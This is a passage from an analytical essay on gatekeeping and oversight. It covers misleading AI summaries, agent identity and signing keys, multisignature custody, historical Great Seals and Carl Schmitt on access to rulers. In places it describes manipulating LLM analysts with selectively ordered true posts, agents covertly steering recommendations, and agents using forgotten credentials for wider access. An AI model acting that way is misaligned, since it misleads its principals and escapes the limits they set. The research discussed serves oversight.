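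The flowchart failed for a reason that applies well beyond software. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A neat account of the process strengthens that impression while hiding the step that went wrong. But participants felt lost when the display showed nothing about the process, so removing the account altogether would not solve the problem.

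In the third study the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report the results as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the typical spread between people. Participants found errors faster with the new interface (0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was correct (0.85). If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.85 means that the average participant with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those with the old one.

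With only twelve people in the sample, a real improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected, and the rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain. But if that rise holds up, a clearer summary could make the director quicker and more confident without making her right more often. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual practice of summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

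They also list what the displays fail to convey: information the agent looked for and didn't find, sources it never consulted, and choices that mattered but didn't seem worth interrupting anyone about. If the port's agent tries to check a bidder's court record while the court's website is down, a summary of what it learned won't mention courts, and the director won't find the omission odd.

### What the text leaves out and overstates

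Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models for conclusions broader than the original scientific texts supported. For example, a study may report that a treatment helped the patients it enrolled, while the summary states that the treatment helps patients. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, and asking for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

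Newer systems have replaced the models in that study, so the percentages are probably out of date, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models they tested tended to do worse than the older ones. The error matters for approval because the omitted words ("in these patients", "if the port dredges the berth") are often the ones that would have made an approver hesitate.

Something similar happened with the preference agents in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. The agents always chose one of the options offered, while people sometimes chose neither. The agents were also much more likely to give "strong" answers where people gave "somewhat". Agents and people rarely took opposite sides, so checking only which side the agents took would have revealed few problems. An approver who is told that a firm strongly prefers a twenty-year lease, when its manager only leaned that way, may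 never propose a ten-year one.

A summary can also add claims that aren't in the record. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues had AI analysts report on social media posts about breaking news. The posts were all truthful, but the researchers had selected and ordered them to suggest a rumour that no post established. The analysts often supplied the missing link themselves and reported it with confidence. In one case, a feed about a siege included a count of 13 people, which an analyst took to be the number of hostages. When another model reviewed the analysts' reports alongside the original posts, it often let such claims stand.

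The researchers set out to mislead the models, so ordinary records should cause fewer errors of this kind. But a bidder who writes to the port's agent can also put two true statements side by side and leave the agent to connect them in its summary. A person who checks each statement in the summary against the messages will find both there. Hu and colleagues got better judgements from the models by adding a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, without relying on inferences that connect posts. The director could ask for the same check in her summaries, with a mark beside every connection the agent has inferred.

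### When a narrower choice helps

Filtering doesn't always make decisions worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, describes a system that avoids this by giving the person fewer options.

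They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn the player chooses a burning tile to deal with. An AI agent gives every possible choice a score, scaled so that the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the system fades out the tiles that score too far below the best. The player can't select those. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.92, 0.85 and 0. With the permitted gap set at 0.1, the player may choose between two tiles, and at 0.2 between three. At 0 only the AI's favourite is left, and at 1 the player has every option. (The real system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best, so that a slight change in the gap produces only a slight change in the results.)

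The researchers then searched for the gap that gave the best results. Players with this help did about 30% better than players on their own and more than 2% better than the AI agent playing alone. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the AI, which was already much better at the game than people, but leaving the remaining choice to the players also helped.

In this design, the AI rules out poor moves, and the person may notice something its scores leave out. For example, Straitouri and colleagues suggest that a doctor who has talked to the patient knows things that are hard to put into data. Because nobody can choose a faded tile, the method doesn't depend on people knowing when to trust the AI.

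The game suited this method because every round ended with a score, so the researchers could test many settings and keep the best. The system also aimed at the same result as the player. The port, by contrast, leases a quay perhaps once in ten years, nobody learns what the rejected bids would have brought in, and the people who set up the agent may want something different from the director. She could still use the method for small, frequent decisions with measurable results, such as which berth to give an arriving ship. For the quay, an agent that fades out two of the three firms limits her options as the port's analyst did.

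### Taking part while the agent works

Another response to the problems with summaries is to involve the person while the work is under way. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel and pauses for the user when it is about to change data or formulas, or to make a choice that later steps depend on. It groups the small operations in between. At each pause the user sees what the agent did, the formula and the cells concerned, and can ask why or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

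The researchers first tried a simpler version on eight people, who had 15 minutes to plan the restocking of a food warehouse. The participants liked seeing the agent's steps, but one said it didn't explain why it had picked one option over others. Five hesitated to change anything because they couldn't tell how a change would affect later steps. All eight wanted help with reviewing, since they often didn't know what to question.

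Sixteen people then used both PISTA and an ordinary agent of equal ability. With PISTA, they caught errors that, in the researchers' judgement, a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. They also understood the result better and felt they had helped to produce it. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that real oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better reviews at the end are not enough.

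The errors that PISTA's users caught are the strongest part of this evidence. Their feeling of joint authorship is harder to interpret, because most of the analysts in the coin-toss trial felt much the same about recommendations that their agents had steered. Those analysts also took part during the work, but PISTA stopped at each consequential choice and let users see the alternative played out, and its agent had no hidden side to argue. The full title of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* ends with the warning that "participation may drive overtrust". Giving PISTA's agent a secret preference and counting how often users at each stop chose the other option would settle the matter, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

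Taking part also uses up the time that summaries were supposed to save. An employee whose agents already produce half a week's reading can't sit beside them while they work. Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures that forced people to think made them rely less on wrong advice, but people preferred the easier systems with which they did worse. A director can therefore give this much attention to only a few decisions. She needs to choose them before the agent starts, because afterwards she will be relying on the summary to know which ones mattered.

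### The SCHUFA ruling

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about who decides when a person signs off on a machine's output (Case C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which scores how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to banks. After a lender received a poor score for a woman and rejected her loan application, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

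The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges also noted that under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would owe her none if it hadn't decided anything.

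In the terms used here, the Court based its ruling on SCHUFA's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority. The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

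How far the reasoning applies to AI-written summaries is unsettled. It should apply to a summary that rates a loan applicant or a job candidate, if the person who signs almost always follows the rating. It fits less easily when a summary contains no score but influences the signer by leaving things out. Article 22 also protects only human beings, so a shipping company that lost the quay because of a slanted summary couldn't rely on it.

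"Draws strongly" may be the hardest part to apply. If a bank follows a score in 95% of cases, its staff may be deferring to the score, or they may be studying each file and agreeing because the score is accurate. The rate of agreement would be the same in both cases. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin could tell deference from agreement only because they used randomization, and a bank can hardly give real applicants random credit scores. But it could ask its loan officers to record their own view of some files before they see the score, and then count how often the score changes their minds.

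## Seals, signatures and signing keys

Institutions use marks such as seals and signatures because the people who carry out decisions usually cannot question the person who made them. For example, a bank clerk opening a rent account for a port's new tenant has the lease, but she has never met the port director and cannot ask her whether it is genuine. The clerk looks instead for a stamp she has seen before. If the port issues 2,000 documents a year and each passes through five outside offices, checking them all by telephone would take 10,000 calls, or about 40 every working day.

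Relying on the stamp also protects the clerk. If the lease turns out to be false, she can show her manager that the stamp was correct, but if she delays a genuine one because the rent looks odd to her, she has to explain why. People who handle stamped documents therefore have little reason to check further, and whoever keeps the stamp can rely on them not to.

### What a mark proves

The clerk may treat the stamp as proof that the port issued the lease, that nobody has altered the text since, that whoever issued it had the right to issue it, and that the director weighed the bids and chose this tenant, but the stamp is good evidence for only some of these claims.

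| What the bank wants to know | What it can learn from the stamp | Where else it could look |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued the lease | Someone had the port's stamp that day | The registrar's record of its use |
| Whether anyone has altered the text | A little, if every page has a stamp | The port's own copy |
| Whether the issuer had the right | Nothing | The port's statutes |
| Whether the director judged the matter | Nothing | The director herself |

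The deputy director could stamp a lease on a quay that only the director may let, and the stamp would look the same as on a properly approved lease. It would also look the same if the director had signed forty leases in a row without reading them. Most of the time the clerk's trust in the stamp does no harm, because a well-run office stamps a lease only after deciding to grant it. A dishonest keeper of the stamp relies on the clerk not noticing when no such decision was made.

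Older marks had similar limits. Wax that closed a letter broke when someone opened it, so an unbroken seal was fair evidence that nobody had tampered with the contents. A seal hung on a cord from an open charter was evidence of where the charter came from, but a reader who suspected a change in the text had to look for scrape marks on the parchment. Institutions that care whether the signer understood the document usually add a procedure, such as having a notary watch her sign and ask whether she knows what she is signing.

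A digital signature is far better evidence that nobody has changed the text. The director has a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software reduces the lease to a fingerprint, a number that changes if someone alters even a comma, and combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature. The bank's software uses the public key to recover the fingerprint from the signature, and compares it with the fingerprint of the lease on the clerk's desk.

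RSA, a widely used method, works the same way with tiny numbers. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the lease, which has the fingerprint 4, the director's software raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check the signature, the bank raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the lease's fingerprint. If someone raises the rent and the altered lease has the fingerprint 5, the signature still yields 4, so the bank rejects the lease.

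A forger would need the private key, 7. He could find it by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, because the private key is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and then divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Splitting 33 is easy, but real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can split in a practical amount of time.

The signature proves that someone used the private key on exactly this text. The bank connects the key to the director through a certificate, in which another party vouches that the public key is hers. The signature would be just as valid if she had signed without reading the text, or if an AI agent with access to her key had signed while she was asleep.

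### What the keeper of a mark can do

A gatekeeper who holds a seal or signing key can use it without the principal's approval. A port registrar, for example, could stamp a false lease. This is most tempting when the principal no longer makes each mark in person, as when the ailing Henry VIII let others apply a stamp of his signature.

A keeper can also refuse to use the seal. In January 1642, when Charles I wanted to arrest five members of the House of Commons, Lord Keeper Edward Littleton, who had custody of the Great Seal of England, declined to put it on the proclamation for their arrest. Refusal is riskier for a keeper than quiet misuse because the principal learns of it at once. To survive refusing, the keeper needs either a reason that others will accept, such as doubt that the order is lawful, or protection from someone the principal cannot ignore.

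A gatekeeper who delays can get some of the effect of refusing with less of the risk. If the winning firm's offer to the port lapses after 30 days and the registrar takes 31 to stamp the lease, he has in effect refused it. Under a statute of 1535, a royal grant normally passed through several offices. The king signed a bill, clerks of the signet turned it into a letter to the Lord Privy Seal, his clerks turned that into a warrant to the Lord Chancellor, and the Chancellor applied the Great Seal. Each office took a fee and could hold up the paper, but each could also notice a false or foolish grant, which is the argument for having so many. Parliament simplified the procedure in 1851 and again in 1884.

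These powers depend on outsiders honouring the mark. If the port tells the bank and the land registry that the old stamp is no longer valid, the registrar can no longer use it. But the port needs to tell them through a channel he doesn't control, since it can hardly use the old stamp to authenticate a letter announcing the new one.

### The two Great Seals of 1643

In May 1642, with civil war approaching, Lord Keeper Littleton sent the Great Seal to the king at York and then fled there himself, leaving Parliament at Westminster without the seal. Judges' commissions, writs for new elections and many other acts of government needed it, so its keeper could hold up much public business from two hundred miles away.

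The Commons pressed for a new seal in 1643. Counterfeiting the king's seal had been treason since 1351, and the Lords held out for months before agreeing. In November the two Houses passed an ordinance that cancelled everything the king's seal had authorised since it left Westminster, and gave the new seal to six commissioners. The new seal still bore the king's image, because Parliament claimed to be governing in his name.

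England now had two Great Seals, and nobody could tell which to obey by comparing the wax. The king's seal was genuine by the ordinary test, since it had an unbroken line of keepers, but courts at Westminster stopped accepting it. Courts in Oxford, where the king had his headquarters, accepted no other. Custody of the seal had given the king power over everyone who had no other seal to turn to. He lost that power in London once Parliament could offer another seal, with courts and soldiers to back it.

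When Oxford surrendered in 1646, Parliament got hold of the king's seal and ordered a smith to break it. After the monarchy returned in 1660, a new Parliament passed an act confirming most of the court judgments of the intervening years, because so many people had come to rely on them.

James II also overestimated the seal's power. When he fled London in December 1688, he is said to have dropped it in the Thames, apparently hoping that nobody could summon a Parliament without it. Leading politicians asked William of Orange to call elections by letter instead, and the resulting convention met in January 1689 and gave him and his wife the crown.

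### The assent of 1811

George III relapsed into mental illness late in 1810. Unlike the king in 1643, who objected to what others did in his name, he could not form a view in 1811. His ministers wanted an act of Parliament to make his eldest son regent. The act required the king's assent, but they needed the act because he was too ill to give it.

The ministers used a method that an earlier government had devised during the king's illness of 1788–89 but had not needed, because he recovered. Normally the Lord Chancellor put the Great Seal on a commission to give royal assent only with a warrant signed by the king himself. This time the two Houses passed resolutions telling him to seal it without one. The commissioners named in the document then gave assent in the king's name on 5 February 1811, and the Prince of Wales became regent.

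The seal was genuine, the right officer applied it, and nobody had altered the text. His authority to apply it depended on whether the two Houses could order him to do so. Everyone involved knew that the seal did not reflect any judgement by the king.

The opposition wanted the Houses simply to ask the prince to take up the royal power, which would have avoided the pretence. It could also object that if the Houses could order the seal onto this bill, nothing in the procedure stopped them from ordering it onto any other. The ministers could reply that a prince who took power at the Houses' request would have all of it, whereas an act could restrict him in law, as the Regency Act did for the first year.

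The ministers' method worked because the people who had to honour the seal accepted it, and no rival was offering another seal. The Chancellor and the Houses also needed each other, since he would have usurped the king's power by sealing the commission on his own initiative, and they would have had only a resolution without him. The procedure was very different from a secretary secretly signing for a sick employer because it was public and served a single purpose, although the principal did not decide what the mark approved in either case.

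### Keys for AI agents

An AI agent that prepares leases and payments for the port also needs marks that other parties will honour, and someone has to do each job the stamp involved.

| Job | With the port's stamp | With a signing key that an AI agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing | The port orders a stamp | An administrator creates a key and registers it as the director's |
| Holding | The registrar keeps it in his cabinet | The key is on a server or device, where the agent may be able to use it |
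| Delegating | The director asks the registrar to stamp for her | The director lets the agent act within limits |
| Revoking | The port announces that the stamp is invalid | The administrator cancels the key, and every service has to find out |

Institutions have not settled how to do these jobs for agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper consisting largely of questions. These include how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to trace its actions back to a human authorisation.

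The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the director's own account. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, NIST warns that giving agents personal and company passwords has quickly become common. As a result, services often record an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards for online services.

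Suppose the port's agent signs a lease through the director's account. The log lists her as the signer, and she has no good way to prove that she didn't sign it. But if she signs a lease herself and regrets it, she can blame the agent, and the port would struggle to disprove it. Both sides have lost what security specialists call non-repudiation, meaning that a person cannot credibly deny what she did.

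Giving the agent its own credential helps only if the credential is hard for anyone else to use. Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that gives any program that presents it access to a service. NIST says these keys don't prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. Like the registrar's stamp, an API key works for whoever has it, but a thief can copy the key without taking the original. NIST recommends methods in which the agent must also prove that it has a second secret, which it never sends over the network, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless by itself.

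Some AI agents operate a web browser as a person would, clicking buttons in the user's account. South says it is nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's, so a service may have to treat the agent as the user.

### Signing for someone else

Secretaries have long signed letters for their employers by writing "pp" and their own name beside the employer's, so the reader can see who authorised the letter and who signed it. South recommends a digital equivalent for AI agents. The user logs in and agrees to let the agent do certain things. An authorisation server, the system that hands out permissions, then issues a token, a signed record that the agent presents to other services. The token names the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it in separate fields, so a service can log both and apply stricter limits to the agent than to the person.

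*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a second kind of agent, which runs from start to finish without a user. A process that renews berth permits overnight may have nobody to name in the user field. The port then needs to record which official answers for the process. Otherwise, everyone can make the registrar's old excuse that the stamp was in the cabinet and anyone could have used it.

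With two names on a token, a bank has better evidence of who acted, but it still needs to know whether the action was within the agent's authority. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that at a November 2026 webinar, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing government systems can answer such questions. She rated checking the identity of the person who approves an action as strong, establishing on whose behalf an agent acts as partial, and proving that someone may represent a company as weak. Confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". These ratings are one specialist's judgement, but they fit the history of seals and signatures, which have always been better at showing who approved something than whether that person had the authority to do so.

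Eichholtzer proposed that every grant of authority should record who gave it, who may use it, what it permits, how long it lasts, whether the holder can act alone or only jointly, and whether the holder can pass it on. A service could check the grant against a live register, as Finland's Suomi.fi allows, or accept a digitally signed document that the agent carries. She compared the signed document to a sealed letter of authority, which the recipient can check offline. However, an offline recipient can't tell whether the principal has since withdrawn the authority. A register solves that problem but makes everyone dependent on whoever runs it.

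None of this shows that the user judged the particular matter. South describes a payment protocol from Google in which a shopper signs an "Intent Mandate" with general instructions, and later a "Cart Mandate" that approves one specific purchase. For tasks that the shopper authorised in advance, the agent may produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. A Cart Mandate may therefore be evidence that the shopper approved this basket, or only that she approved a rule that the basket satisfies. Either can be a reasonable basis for a sale, but anyone who later asks whether she chose the goods will need to know which it was.

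Dominic Forrest, iProov's technology chief, raised the same problem at an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An agent may present a valid passkey, a login credential that replaces a password, even though nobody has verified what it intends to do. iProov sells identity checks and stands to gain from this concern, but the distinction between a valid credential and a verified intention is sound.

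### Passing authority on and taking it back

The port's agent may divide its work among other agents, each of which needs some authority, ideally less than the agent that delegated the work. South describes two ways to do this. In one, the first agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for each helper. In the other, the token's format lets any holder add restrictions and pass on the narrower version without contacting the server. The second method is faster and works when the server is down, and a service can still verify that nobody has loosened the limits.

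But narrowing each token doesn't limit the total. Suppose the finance officer lets the agent spend up to €50,000, and the agent gives each of three helpers a token with the same limit. No helper can exceed the original limit, but together they can spend €150,000. If the agent cuts the tokens to €20,000, €20,000 and €10,000, the total is sure to stay within €50,000 only if each token can be used just once. To enforce a shared budget, someone has to keep a running count, which means going back to a central server or a common ledger.

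Taking authority back is harder still. South calls revocation largely unsolved, especially where agents have passed tokens along without contacting the issuer, because there is no clear way to send the cancellation down the chain. If a helper makes 40 requests a minute and its token lasts an hour, a service that checks only the expiry time may accept 2,400 requests after the finance officer has changed her mind. South suggests also limiting the number of uses, so that a token good for 25 requests would stop working after 25, whether or not the service had received the cancellation.

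Standards groups are working on ways for services to alert one another when someone cancels a credential, but every service in the chain has to take part. South also distinguishes cancelling an agent's current tokens from removing its identity. An agent that loses its tokens but stays on the port's register may be able to ask for new ones. NIST adds that agents pursuing a goal may come across forgotten credentials that nobody cancelled and use them to gain wider access than anyone gave them.

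### The administrator as keeper of the seal

The port's computer administrator has no right to lease a quay and may not know that one is vacant. But he can create a key in the director's name, reset her password, widen the agent's permissions or cancel the registrar's. The registrar has only one stamp, but the administrator can create any number of keys that will pass all the bank's checks. He can also refuse or delay access, as the old keepers did, by leaving a request at the bottom of his list.

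Good security practice can add to the administrator's power. South recommends that services leave decisions about permission to a dedicated authorisation server, so that an organisation can apply one set of rules and cancel access in one place. A port that did this would close many gaps that an agent or a thief could exploit, and would also give whoever runs the server custody of every mark. The administrator may not work for the port, since companies such as Microsoft and Okta now sell systems that issue and manage agents' identities. The case for centralising is still strong, because the director cannot supervise thirty separate sets of permissions. But she needs to watch the person who runs the central one more closely than she watched the registrar.

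An independent record is the most useful check. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for a distinct identity for every agent, traceable to whoever launched it; access that is minimal, temporary and revocable; and a log of the agent's actions that it cannot alter. A log that the administrator can alter protects the director from the agent but not from the administrator. She could have copies sent straight to an outside auditor, who can compare the leases her key signed with those she remembers granting.

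These principles are recommendations, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The February paper drew about 650 responses, according to Ryan Galluzzo, one of its authors, and most respondents who addressed the question of standards preferred adapting existing ones to inventing new ones. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted a working draft on what a system should do when it cannot permit an action until something else happens, such as a person approving it.

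There is also an argument for identifying agents less thoroughly. After several groups discussed agents at a November 2026 meeting of the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what that implies for the people they act for. South notes that the records that let an auditor trace an agent's actions across services also let others build a detailed profile of its user. A bank reading a lease needs to know that the director authorised it, but not what else her agent did that week. Cryptographic methods can prove that an agent has permission without revealing whose it is, but fitting them into existing standards remains difficult.

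### Sharing the signature

An institution can require several keepers instead of watching one. Intelligent CISO's *How Bybit’s multi-signature crypto wallet was compromised* explains how holders of cryptocurrency do this. Different people hold different keys, and a payment is valid only after a set number of the keys have signed it.

Call the number of holders n and the number who must sign t. Any t of them can act without the rest. To block a payment, enough holders must refuse that fewer than t remain. If b refuse, n − b remain, and n − b is smaller than t as soon as b reaches n − t + 1. With five holders this gives:

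| Rule | Holders who can act together | Holders who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The number of holders needed to sign and the number needed to block a signature always add up to n + 1, here 6. Requiring more signatures therefore makes it harder for a few holders to act alone but easier for a few to block everyone else. Under the 1-of-5 rule, any holder can issue a false lease, as the registrar could, and the others cannot prevent it. Under 5 of 5, nobody can issue a false lease alone, but each holder can refuse, delay or bargain over every genuine one, and a single lost key stops all signing.

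The same trade-off appears in the probabilities. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, and dishonest holders cooperate. Suppose instead that all are honest, but each has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the port needs a signature.

| Rule | Dishonest holders can act | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
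| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The middle rule does fairly well on both counts, which helps explain its appeal. Britain's Regency Act of 1937 applies it to the problem that Parliament had to improvise a solution to in 1811. Any three of five people can declare the monarch incapable of performing the royal functions, provided their evidence includes that of physicians. The five are the monarch's spouse, the Lord Chancellor, the Speaker of the House of Commons, the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge. Any three can also prevent a declaration by refusing to join it.

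A 3-of-5 rule, which requires signatures from three of five keys, stops one person from acting alone only if nobody controls three of the keys. An assistant who looks after the devices of three signers can act alone, and so can an AI agent that can use three signers' keys. An administrator who can change the list of signers can do the same by adding three keys of his own, so the rule also has to cover changes to the list.

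Signers may also be otherwise independent but all read the same screen. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers in the 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved something other than the transaction they saw. In such a case each signature is valid, but extra signers add hardly any protection. Extra approvers likewise add little when one model writes all their summaries.

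The port would do better to have one of the five signers check the lease through a different channel than to add a sixth signer, which would not help here. That signer could, for instance, use a separate device that displays the exact text the key is about to sign, or read the rent and the term aloud to the director over the telephone.

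## Deciding who may meet the decision-maker

The port director's secretary has to put a call through before anyone can read a lease aloud to the director over the telephone. The secretary holds no key and hasn't read the bids, but she kept one firm's manager away from the director by offering him a date after the decision. If he could have put everything he wanted to say in a letter, she only withheld information, as the analyst does when he leaves a fact out of his note, and controlling personal access is a kind of filtering. If a meeting would have given him something that a letter couldn't, controlling access is a separate source of power.

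### What a meeting offers that a letter does not

A visitor can respond to the decision-maker's doubts as she raises them. Suppose the firm's accounts show a loss because it bought two ferries last year. In a letter, the manager has two pages to address ten doubts the director might have. In a meeting, she can tell him which one worries her, he can explain the ferries, and she can ask what they cost.

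He can also win favour for reasons unrelated to the quay. The director may warm to him, or find it harder to refuse him in person than to refuse a name on a list.

He may leave with a decision. If the director says "You can have it from March", he will write to thank her that afternoon, and she would have to break her word to change her mind. Nobody was there to argue against him, but if he had asked by letter, the letter would have gone to the analyst for comment.

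The manager also sees the director herself, and may notice that she is ill, that she has never heard of the court case everyone at the port is discussing, or that an assistant answers every question for her. Unlike the analyst, who influences what the director learns, the secretary influences what outsiders learn about her. Someone who keeps every visitor away can give orders in the name of a principal who is too ill to object, and people outside will have trouble finding out.

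### Whether a closed door is only another filter

A sceptic can describe all four advantages as filtering. The story of the ferries is information the director lacked. Her liking for the manager is a judgement of his character, based on what she saw of him. The promise is a matter of timing, and the analyst also gains from timing when he delivers his note late. The manager's impression of her health matters only if he reports it to someone, such as the port's board, and then the secretary has filtered what the board knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could cover the whole meeting, because it treats anything that changes the judge's beliefs as a signal.

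The sceptic is right about much of what secretaries do. A caller who only wants to report that a berth needs dredging loses nothing if the secretary takes a message and delivers it.

A gatekeeper can control who meets a decision-maker without controlling what she reads, and vice versa. Suppose a director is choosing between bids from three firms, with an analyst to summarise the bids and a secretary to manage her appointments. If she receives every bid and reference unopened and has time to read them all, the analyst has no influence. But if the secretary admits the manager of only one firm, he can ask what it would take to beat the others, raise his offer by 5% and get the director to agree to it. Nobody could have kept that offer out of her files, because it didn't exist until she and the manager started bargaining. Now suppose that anyone may see the director for ten minutes, but the analyst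 writes the only account of the bids. She meets all three managers but has only his note and their sales talk to go on.

Outsiders can more easily tell when a gatekeeper controls access than when she controls information. A firm whose good reference the analyst left out will probably never know, but the manager whom the secretary turned away knows at once, and knows whose favor to seek next time. Control of access therefore gives a gatekeeper something to trade, which helps explain the crowd at Sejanus's door. It also makes her easier to catch, because the people she excludes can complain if they can find someone else to complain to.

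So personal access is a separate route, although it overlaps with filtering whenever a visitor brings only facts that he could have written down.

### Carl Schmitt's argument

The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that nobody can hold power without such gatekeepers. Radio stations broadcast his *Dialogue on Power and on Access to the Powerful* (1954), a conversation between Schmitt and a young man.

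Schmitt begins by claiming that power over people comes from other people. He says modern city-dwellers no longer believe that it comes from God or nature. A ruler is therefore a human being whom others obey, mainly because they want protection.

Rulers have the same narrow limits as other people. Even Genghis Khan had to sleep. The most absolute monarch relies on reports and advisers, and can take in only a tiny part of the true and false information around him.

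Schmitt concludes that whoever informs the ruler already has a share of his power. The informant may be a minister who countersigns documents or someone who has found an indirect way to reach the ruler. He only has to supply the ruler with impressions and motives.

Rulers who resent this dependence look for other informants and come to depend on them instead. Schmitt mentions the caliph Harun al-Rashid, who visited the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to learn the truth, and Frederick the Great, who in his distrustful old age spoke openly only to his valet Fredersdorf. Schmitt has the dates wrong in the second example, since Fredersdorf died in 1758, when Frederick was 45 and had 28 years left to reign.

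Schmitt concludes that an antechamber of indirect influence forms around every room where someone holds power, with a corridor leading to the ruler. Ministers and ambassadors wait there alongside confessors, doctors, secretaries and mistresses. He thinks institutions can and should curb the abuses but cannot abolish the antechamber.

Schmitt finally argues that the more power one person holds, the fiercer and quieter the struggle over the corridor becomes. Someone who controls all access to one member of the US House of Representatives affects one vote in 435, while someone who controls all access to an absolute king affects the whole decision. The corridor also isolates the ruler further, lifting him into a "stratosphere" where he can reach only the people who indirectly rule him. When the young man asks whether this is just a fault of one-man rule, Schmitt replies that it happens every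 day, on a large or small scale, wherever people have power over others.

### Bismarck's letter and the marquis's privilege

One of Schmitt's two longer examples is Otto von Bismarck's resignation as German chancellor in March 1890. Bismarck and the young emperor Wilhelm II disagreed about much of foreign and domestic policy, but Schmitt finds that the core of the resignation letter is a dispute about who could meet whom. Bismarck insisted that he could receive anyone he liked in his own house, and that the emperor, as king of Prussia, could not hear a report from a Prussian minister unless Bismarck, the minister-president, was present.

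The other example is Friedrich Schiller's play *Don Carlos*. A confessor and a general, the Duke of Alba, control access to Philip II of Spain until the king orders his servants to admit the Marquis of Posa without announcing him. The confessor whispers to Alba that their time is over. Gaining access to the king later leads to Posa's death.

These examples make a better case than Schmitt's argument does that controlling access is a separate route to power from controlling information. His argument is mostly about reports, which would make the antechamber a place where information is filtered. But the confessor despairs before he knows what Posa will tell the king, because he has lost control over whom the king meets. A Prussian minister could have given the same report with Bismarck in the room, but Bismarck would then have had a chance to oppose any decision that came of it.

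The weakest step in Schmitt's argument is the one from informing the ruler to sharing his power. In Aghion and Tirole's account, an adviser has real authority only while the principal knows less than the adviser and trusts his aims. A king depends less on each of five informants who detest one another than he would on a single informant. Schmitt could answer that someone chose the five, but then the power belongs to whoever chose them, who may be the king. His concept of the antechamber is also so broad, covering both Richelieu and Rasputin, that it is hard to think of a government without one. The claim about concentration is easier to test.

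### Schmitt's past and his later readers

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and in 1934 published a defence of Hitler's killings of political opponents. Thomas McCarthy, who edited a series of English translations of Schmitt's work, ranked him among the most visible academic supporters of the new regime. After the war, American interrogators questioned Schmitt at Nuremberg.

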